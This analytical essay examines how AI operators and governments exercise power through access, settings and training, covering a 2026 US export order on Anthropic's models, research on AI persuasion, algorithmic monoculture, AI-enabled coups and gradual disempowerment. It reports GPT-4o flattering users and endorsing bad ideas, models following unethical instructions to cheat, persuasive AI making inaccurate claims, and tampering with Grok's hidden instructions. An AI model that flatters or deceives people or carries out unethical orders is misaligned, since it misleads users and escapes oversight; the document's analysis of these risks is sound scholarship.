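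Those customers had no notice, and Anthropic had hardly any. Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. It has done so fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security, an online law journal. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Lutnick cited the export regulations and didn't mention cybersecurity. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

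Lawyers disagreed about whether the regulations covered the case. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short. Rozenshtein raised the possibility that a model's dangerous answers count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, without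 reference to particular answers.

On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised government evaluators expanded early access to its most advanced models and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued work it was already doing with the government. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

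### When a government acts through an operator

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general form of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks for money and information tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

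One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation whose network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Those banks had joined the network because it was useful, and the disconnection did the most harm to those that relied on it most.

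The order to Anthropic created a chokepoint, but Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans and had to turn everyone away, whereas SWIFT could disconnect a named bank. The order therefore harmed the United States as well. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Reliable identity checks would prevent much of that harm. A later order could then exclude users from a single country without most Americans noticing, so officials would have less reason to hold back.

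Washington didn't use the June order to extract anything from a foreign state, so the order is better evidence of what the government could do than of international coercion. A rule the Commerce Department announced later in 2026 comes closer to Farrell and Newman's theory. The department intends it to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Such a rule works through the companies that rent out the chips.

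The panopticon effect is plausible here but hard to document. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days and has promised to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse. It hasn't promised to hand over customers' conversations. But a court or an agency can demand data that a company keeps, so a foreign ministry using Fable has to consider American law as well as Anthropic's intentions.

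A decision to cut off a customer is the operator's own if the operator was free to keep serving that customer. OpenAI was free to go on supplying Cursor, and in the end it did. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers in June but couldn't lawfully do so until Commerce agreed. The remedy therefore differs. A legal duty to serve might have restrained OpenAI, but it probably would not have helped Fable's users, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order. Giving officials more power over operators could make such orders easier to issue.

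Anthropic and the government share responsibility for some decisions. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos itself, but in late June it needed the government's approval to restore American organisations' access. It designed Fable's new classifier under pressure from officials who could keep the model offline. A programmer whose harmless request Fable now refuses can't tell how much of the refusal reflects Anthropic's judgment and how much reflects the government's. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and its head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. His reaction gave critics a reason to suspect that the government was punishing the company, although it doesn't show why the Commerce Department acted.

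### When refusing service is more than commercial freedom

Operators have good reasons to refuse some customers. A tool for breaking into computers, for example, mostly endangers people other than its buyers. Anthropic claims that Mythos can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If it sold Mythos to anyone with a credit card, some of the harm would fall on hospitals and power companies. Letting defenders use the model first gives them time to repair their software before attackers get something similar. This case for restricting access depends on Anthropic's claim being true, and the claim also serves as advertising for Mythos.

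Suppliers also need some freedom to choose whom they deal with. If the law required OpenAI to keep supplying a company that had broken its terms, OpenAI would lose its quickest way to enforce them and would have to rely on lawsuits. Suppliers also have a reason not to turn away good customers, since they usually lose the sale to a competitor. This is why people don't expect a bakery, for example, to hold a hearing before it refuses an order.

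This reasoning assumes that the customer can get something comparable elsewhere. Cursor could, at least for now, because OpenAI's models handled a small share of its traffic and programmers could reach them in other ways. If the share had been 95% and OpenAI had also blocked the other routes, the same decision, made for the same reason, might have destroyed Cursor's business, and OpenAI would have had the same right under the contract to make it.

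An operator's reason for refusing service justifies only some refusals. Danger to third parties is a reason to keep Mythos from an anonymous buyer, but it doesn't justify refusing a hospital's qualified security team on the grounds that the hospital rents its servers from a competitor. Similarly, a company's breach of contract supports safeguards against that company, but it is a weaker reason for a step that mainly sends programmers to the supplier's own product. OpenAI's decision had elements of both a safeguard and such a step. Its distrust of SpaceX had some basis, and the later agreement suggests that contractual protections could meet at least part of the concern. However, the agreement's terms are secret, and OpenAI says that technical progress also helped.

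An operator could make its refusals easier to accept by publishing its criteria, giving rejected applicants a reason and letting someone outside the company review the decision. But detailed criteria can help an attacker pose as a defender, and a month-long review is too slow when a bypass is spreading. In urgent cases, the operator could suspend access first and allow a review soon afterwards, giving less notice when harm is already occurring than in a commercial dispute.

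Anthropic asked for something similar when it was subject to such a decision itself. In its June 12 statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A hospital that Anthropic has left out of Project Glasswing could reasonably ask the company for the same kind of process.

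## Control over behaviour: how one model's settings reach millions of decisions

A model's behaviour can change from one month to the next, even for customers who keep their access to it. The operator controls this behaviour through training, standing instructions, defaults and updates, and many of its choices apply to every customer at once.

Training has the deepest effect. A developer first trains a model to predict text and then trains it further to prefer some answers to others. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) describes how Anthropic has done the further training. One copy of the model writes two answers to a prompt, and another copy ranks them against a list of written principles, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic uses the rankings to adjust the model and repeats the process over many prompts. The principles in the first version overlapped and sometimes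 conflicted, so the model did much of the interpreting.

Customers of a closed model can't inspect its parameters. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a single direction in its internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic text. She changed what the model wrote by strengthening or removing this component of its activity during generation. A company could use the same method to bias a model without changing any instruction that a user might discover, although Tam's experiment isn't evidence that any company has done so.

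Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. An employee can rewrite them in minutes. Defaults are what a model does unless asked otherwise, such as how long its answers are and whether it mentions the case against its own advice. It is hard to see what a neutral default would be, because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, a writing assistant always has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to offer. An update can change all of these settings at once. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, people outside the major providers, including researchers, know little about how the companies choose these settings or how often they change them.

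### One change and three customers

Suppose an operator wants its model to repeat fewer falsehoods, so it trains the next version to give less weight to statements that come without evidence. A school uses the model to suggest marks for essays, and it now suggests a lower mark for a pupil who argues from her family's experience than for a classmate who cites a website. A newsroom uses it to summarise public meetings, and the summaries begin to leave out a tenant's complaint but keep the landlord's reply, which came with documents. A recruitment firm uses it to shortlist applicants, and a mechanic who learned the trade in his uncle's garage and has no certificates drops from twelfth place to fortieth.

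Nobody at the school, the newsroom or the recruitment firm chose this change. They would have trouble noticing it because each output looks reasonable by itself. The teacher, who has the essay in front of her, might overrule the mark. A reporter who attended the meeting would catch the omission, but the newsroom probably bought the tool so that reporters could skip meetings. The recruiter never opens the fortieth application. The companies that built the three tools could counteract the change with their own instructions if their tests happened to include a case like the mechanic's. The change would not affect a customer on a fixed version for a time.

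### Intermediary power

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. He distinguishes intermediary power, which shapes people's dealings from a position between them, from extrinsic power, which sets rules for those dealings from outside. A government that wanted to keep the tenant's complaint out of the news would need extrinsic power. It would have to order the editor to omit the complaint, so she would know about the order and could defy it at the risk of a penalty. When the summary omits the complaint, she receives no order, and she can refuse to go along only if the operator has built in a way to do so, such as a link to the full recording.

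Intermediary power also differs from owning a passive conduit, because an AI service selects, rewords and ranks what passes through it. A telephone company can raise a caller's bill or disconnect her, but the line carries whatever she says.

Brokers, editors and matchmakers have always had intermediary power, but each over a limited number of people. Law and language shape the dealings of whole populations, but nobody can change a language alone, and a major change in the law usually takes long preparation. Lazar argues that algorithmic systems combine the reach of law and language with a broker's ability to adapt. They affect billions of people, and the head of one company can redirect them, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he had Facebook's news feed changed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts.

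The definition doesn't cover every use of AI. Lazar excludes a risk score that a judge consults before deciding on bail, because the score informs the judge but doesn't carry communication between people. The recruitment firm's tool is closer to an intermediary, because the mechanic can reach an employer only through it.

Lazar also thinks the real target of safety training is the user, although companies describe it as a way of governing the model. Users lose the option of getting instructions for a bomb, for example. Few people would miss that option, and Lazar doesn't regard such power as wrong in itself, but he thinks it needs justification. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that people are less free when a company can influence them without answering for it, whether or not it uses that power.

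### Grok and GPT-4o

An incident on May 14, 2025, shows how fast a change of settings can spread. People on the social network X who asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about baseball and other unrelated subjects got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions early that morning to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the normal review, but didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the review of changes, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

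The change was deliberate, and users caught it because the new answer appeared even when they asked about unrelated subjects. If it had appeared only when they asked about South Africa, most of them would have had no reason to suspect anything. Publishing the instructions makes that kind of tampering easier to find, though it wouldn't expose a slant that came from training.

The other incident was an accident. In late April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered its users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. Its automated tests had found no problem, and users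 in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days, the company rewrote the model's standing instructions and then restored the earlier version.

OpenAI's quick reversal is a point in favour of central control, because an operator that can spread a fault to every user at once can fix it just as quickly. But the trial result weakens the case that competition will discipline operators. Users preferred the version with the fault, so a rival that flattered less might have lost customers to it.

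### How much slanted output changes minds

Researchers can test whether a less obvious slant would change anyone's opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, could prepare for three weeks, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

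People who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further toward the proposal than people who chatted about a neutral subject, and those who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by less than 7 pence, and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When limited to human length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how operators and their customers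 train and instruct the models.

The researchers in these experiments asked the models to take a side, as a campaign might. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both campaigns had equal access to such models, the suppliers could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A campaign whose requests were refused would have to use a weaker model or human writers.

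A model can also influence people who never asked for its opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues, with more than 2,500 participants. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased toward one answer. Those who had the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5. People who accepted none of its suggestions shifted too. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer that AI can make mistakes did little to reduce the shift.

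A search company sets the default position of AI summaries on its results page. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 participants in which people who saw a summary on a mock results page reported attitudes closer to its stance than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle.

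Users resist a model's persuasion more when they have a reason to distrust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for instance about rent control or trade deficits. ChatGPT tried to correct the belief in three exchanges. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who received no warning, and by 0.86 among those who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the warning reduced persuasion by an estimated 28%. People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

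*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, which can be given before anyone has identified a bias. The warning helped, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who received it still changed their minds about three quarters as much as those who didn't. It also made them less likely to give up mistaken beliefs when the model was instructed to be truthful. A user who distrusts every model equally avoids some manipulation but also loses some good information, and may not be better off.

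### From the laboratory to real campaigns

Most of these participants had agreed to join a study and read what the model wrote. A real campaign has to win voters' attention first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. In the experiment on immigration, the chatbots raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was 0.21 points five weeks later. The researchers estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, against $100 with traditional methods. But campaigns could reach many more voters with traditional methods, so the researchers doubted that chatbots yet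 added much to the threat.

Their models were older than most of those in the 2026 experiments, so their results may underestimate how persuasive a current chatbot is. Getting people's attention is still difficult, and persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

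Opinions about candidates seem harder to shift than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AIhub reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3. Either shift is small, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Other actions may be easier to influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions.

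There is good evidence that persuasion is modest in real campaigns when the persuader has to buy attention. An operator doesn't have to buy it, because people come to its model with questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote. An operator could influence these people repeatedly, though it is still unknown whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

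Some of the best field evidence concerns a social media feed, which ranks other people's posts but doesn't write any. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward more conservative positions. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change, and an earlier experiment on Meta's platforms had also found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. A possible explanation is that what people pick up from an algorithmic feed stays with them after it is turned off. If so, an operator that corrected a slant after a few months might not undo its effect.

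The feed experiment shows that a company's choice of settings can shift people's political opinions during their ordinary use of the internet, without anyone being assigned to persuade them. It can't establish how a chatbot would perform over the same period.

### When many employers use one model

In hiring or benefits decisions, a model can harm someone who never talks to it. Many institutions that use the same model could make the same mistake about the same person.

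Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that makes the same errors for each of them, the probability is one in five. Qualified applicants average two wrong rejections out of ten in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them all on one applicant in five, who is rejected everywhere. An auditor who checked a single employer would find the same 20% error rate either way.

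Computer scientists call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, showed mathematically that it can hurt the employers too. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool, one after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, even if the ranking is wrong. If it judges for itself, it may spot someone the ranking placed too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can gain by adopting a more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two can make worse hires overall than if both had relied on their own less accurate judgment.

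The one-in-ten-million figure is too low even for a world without AI, because human recruiters share prejudices and their errors were never independent. The one-in-five figure is too high, since employers give the same model different criteria and instructions. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated their failures on the same people. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it, so the firm that builds a hiring tool can make the problem better or worse.

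Rival models protect applicants less than they would if their errors were independent, because those errors overlap. With independent errors, moving five of the ten employers to a competitor's model would cut the applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere from 20% to 4%. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues had found a related pattern among commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. All the available systems misclassified some of the same inputs, and when one system improved, it did so mostly on inputs that another already classified correctly.

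Competing models offer better protection against a change that one operator makes alone than against an error they share. After someone altered Grok's instructions, it strayed off topic when people asked about baseball. Other companies' chatbots still answered the question, which made the fault easy to see. Customers can catch some slants by comparing two models, but they would miss an error that both models picked up from similar training data, because the answers would agree.

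An employer could look for such errors by having someone read a random sample of the applications its model rejects. It would sometimes find a good candidate whom its competitors had also missed, but it would have to pay people to read applications, the expense the model was supposed to remove.

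## Why replacing staff with AI can remove a check on those in charge

People paid to read job applications can catch a model's mistakes, and they can also object to what their employer is doing. A recruiter whose manager tells her to reject every applicant over fifty may refuse, resign or call a newspaper. Rulers and executives are limited in what they can do because they need the cooperation of many people like her, and they need fewer such people if AI does the work.

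In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off transport and electricity. He gave up after four days. Most army commanders had helped him at the start by refusing to fight the rebels. Staff can also abandon an elected government or obstruct its reforms, so this check protects the public only when enough staff want it to.

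The number of people involved matters most when a plan has to stay secret. If an unlawful plan needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. If AI cuts the number to five, the chance falls to about 10%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but in reality frightened colleagues keep each other quiet, and one resignation can set off others. A leader who needs only five people can also pick the most loyal.

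Such a change could happen in Nevada's appeals office, although nothing suggests that anyone there intends it. A governor who wanted fewer claimants to win would have to pressure the referees, and any of them might tell a legislator. Once a tool drafts the rulings, one person could change its instructions so that doubtful evidence counts against the claimant. The referees would still have to approve each draft, and some would notice. If the state later dropped that review to save money, the person who edited the instructions might be the only one who knew about the change.

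### Refusal has to be built in

AI models refuse some requests, but only because of their training, instructions or filters. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports experiments in which people gave tasks to human or machine agents and could ask them to cheat. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Cheating in an experiment is very different from helping to overthrow a government, and many people also obey orders they think are wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will refuse an order that an employee would refuse.

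Anthropic has tried to build this kind of refusal into Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a new version of the principles that the company uses in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

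If this kind of training works, it could be a stronger check than human staff. A leader can replace an official who refuses an order with one who will obey, but every copy of a model has the same training and would tend to refuse the same order. But if the training fails, all the copies are likely to comply. The model also has to recognise what it is being asked to do, which is hard when each copy sees only a small, harmless-looking part of a plan.

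Anthropic decides what the document says and can change it, whereas civil servants don't all get their values from one employer. According to a comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version never uses the term "human rights". The 2026 version still addresses some of the same subjects, such as privacy and equal treatment.

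When an institution replaces its staff with a closed model, the model's operator gains some of the staff's power to refuse orders. A model trained by a foreign company might refuse a minister's order that her own officials would have carried out, or carry out one that they would have resisted. An institution can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model, but whoever controls its copy can try to train it not to refuse, which may leave the institution's staff and the public with less protection from its head.

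### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, such as the leaders of a government, an army or an AI company, could take power illegitimately if AI could do the work that earlier usurpers needed soldiers and officials to do. They think the danger is greatest if AI systems are loyal to one person rather than to the law, if someone has given them a hidden loyalty, or if a few people have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's.

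Their safeguards address each of these conditions. Developers and governments would agree on rules against AI helping with a coup and apply them in training and in contracts for government use. Independent experts would test important systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make secret tampering harder. Several bodies that can check one another would have access to the most capable systems, so no single office would have exclusive access.

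That last proposal conflicts with Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos, which is that wide access helps attackers. Giving access to a legislature, a court and an independent auditor would be a reasonable compromise, since more people could detect abuse without the model going on general sale. The rules also have a weakness, because a model trained to obey the law offers little protection against a leader who already controls the courts that interpret it.

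The argument depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. A tool that drafts benefit rulings can't keep control of a city, and a government also needs people to repair power lines and drive fuel trucks. But usurpers would only need to replace enough of the people whose refusal could stop them, and could try to intimidate the others.

### Losing influence without anyone planning it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. If AI replaces people in most roles, the systems will no longer depend on them, and their votes and purchases will have less influence.

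Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their power, and wages would no longer give most people influence over what companies produce. People might still live well on dividends or state benefits while having less and less influence on where investment goes. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could not afford necessities even though the economy was rich.

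In the argument about culture, ideas are like organisms that need a host. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without that limit. The argument's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another, but Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can survive without people.

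States depend on people for taxes, military service and everyday compliance. Kulveit and his colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to become more responsive. A ruler who needs skilled workers has to educate them, and one who needs a willing army can't mistreat its soldiers' families. AI could supply the revenue and much of the policing. It might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them. Elections could continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring the results.

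Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. If AI companies earn most of an economy's profits and many workers lose their jobs, the companies can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Voters might then demand that the state tax the companies and pay everyone an income. That would relieve poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for their income, and the state would depend on the companies for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because a remedy for the economy puts more strain on politics. Asking the state to protect culture from AI has the same drawback, since officials would gain a say over what people may publish.

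In this account, the result can come about without anyone wanting it. Firms adopt AI because their competitors have, and armies adopt it because their enemies might. But the conclusion is much stronger than the evidence offered for it. The economic figures describe a world that depends on human work, so they can't show what would happen in one that doesn't. Kulveit and his colleagues concede that the role of human participation is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates that the point of no return is 15 to 20 years away if nothing is done, but this estimate comes from a simulation, not from observing institutions.

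### The comparison with oil states

The closest real-world parallel is a government that lives on oil. Political scientists call it a rentier state because its income is a rent from a resource rather than a tax on its people's work. In theory, a government that doesn't need taxes can ignore taxpayers and buy the support of the army and the elite. Kulveit and his colleagues expect governments that live on AI profits to behave the same way, but they don't test whether oil has this effect.

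Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons can mislead, because the Gulf monarchies might have been undemocratic without oil, for older reasons. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew.

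Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after about 1980. This explanation fits both sets of results but rests on fewer decades of evidence. It supports the claim that oil helps dictatorships survive better than the claim that oil destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

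If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. Most governments would be like an oil country before nationalisation, because the profits would go to companies based abroad. Such a government would lose the taxes on its citizens' wages without gaining an independent income, and it would have to bargain with those companies. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, is closer to an oil country after nationalisation, provided it can tax them.

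Oil revenue also replaces only taxes. An oil monarchy still needs police officers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse an order. The comparison is therefore some evidence of what happens when people lose the influence that paying taxes gives them, but almost no evidence of what happens when a state no longer needs people to carry out its orders.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that institutions will stop needing people. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factories got little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Many systems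 that predict crime or child abuse still use simple statistical methods from decades ago.

They also expect work to change rather than run out. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. More and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think market forces will drive much of this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

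Slow adoption gives institutions time, but it doesn't by itself refute an argument about gradual change. The prediction about supervision challenges Kulveit and his colleagues more directly, because those in charge still need the people who monitor AI systems. An auditor who can read a system's instructions and records may be better placed to expose wrongdoing than a clerk who saw only her own files. But there would probably be far fewer auditors than there were clerks, and they would work for the person they might have to report. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a human who must approve every decision tends to start approving them without scrutiny.

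Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but Claude has already outperformed professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted tests of this kind in advance, because people often give to charity anyway and the sums are small. The result weakens their general view that human skill is close to the limit, but it doesn't show that AI can persuade a soldier to join a coup.

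"AI as Normal Technology" is less reassuring about concentrated power than its title suggests. It leaves out military AI, and the military may be the institution where people's ability to refuse orders matters most. It also lists concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use AI for their own ends. It describes these risks as serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

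The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* disagrees with many AI safety researchers about the remedy. It warns that strict control of who may have powerful AI would keep expanding the state's authority over research and publishing. It favors resilience, the ability of many separate institutions to withstand and recover from harm, but acknowledges that this is difficult in the United States, where decades of added veto points have made it hard for government to act. Some of those veto points are people who can say no to a president, so removing them would make both good policy and abuse easier.

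### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity* that the gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. The scenarios include feedback that increases the danger but none that slows its growth. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

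He adds that countries will differ. The European Union, which protects workers more than the United States does, may absorb the loss of jobs better, and China's Communist Party can slow or redirect AI as it chooses. These differences are a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and his colleagues predict. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to defend it against those who have lost theirs.

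Jedlička's examples support his case less than they first seem to. The machine breakers didn't stop the machines, and he acknowledges that their direct impact was often brief. The writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts. Strikes depend on employers needing the strikers, and AI might remove that need, so strikes should work best early. Voting and lawsuits don't depend on that need in the same way, although both require officials who will enforce an unwelcome result. He accepts that resistance may fail, that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades.

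### What to look for

Employment figures don't reliably show whether the check is disappearing. A ministry could keep 95% of its staff and still lose most of its internal resistance if the other 5% were the people who signed payments or released records. Conversely, a company could dismiss half its workers without becoming freer to break the law if it kept the lawyers and accountants who could stop it.

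Strikes would be more informative. If AI kept a public service running through a long strike and the strikers returned to work without winning any concessions, that would support the concern, especially if it happened in several industries. If unions in heavily automated industries kept winning concessions, Jedlička's view would look stronger. Leaks are harder to interpret, because fewer leaks could mean that fewer people know about wrongdoing or that there is less of it.

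Testing the claim about states requires comparing countries over time. If the claim is right, a government will pay less attention to ordinary citizens as its revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI companies, and the change will be larger than in similar countries where the shift hasn't happened. If the labour share stayed near 60%, as it has through earlier waves of automation, this prediction could not be tested, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have the stronger argument about the economy.

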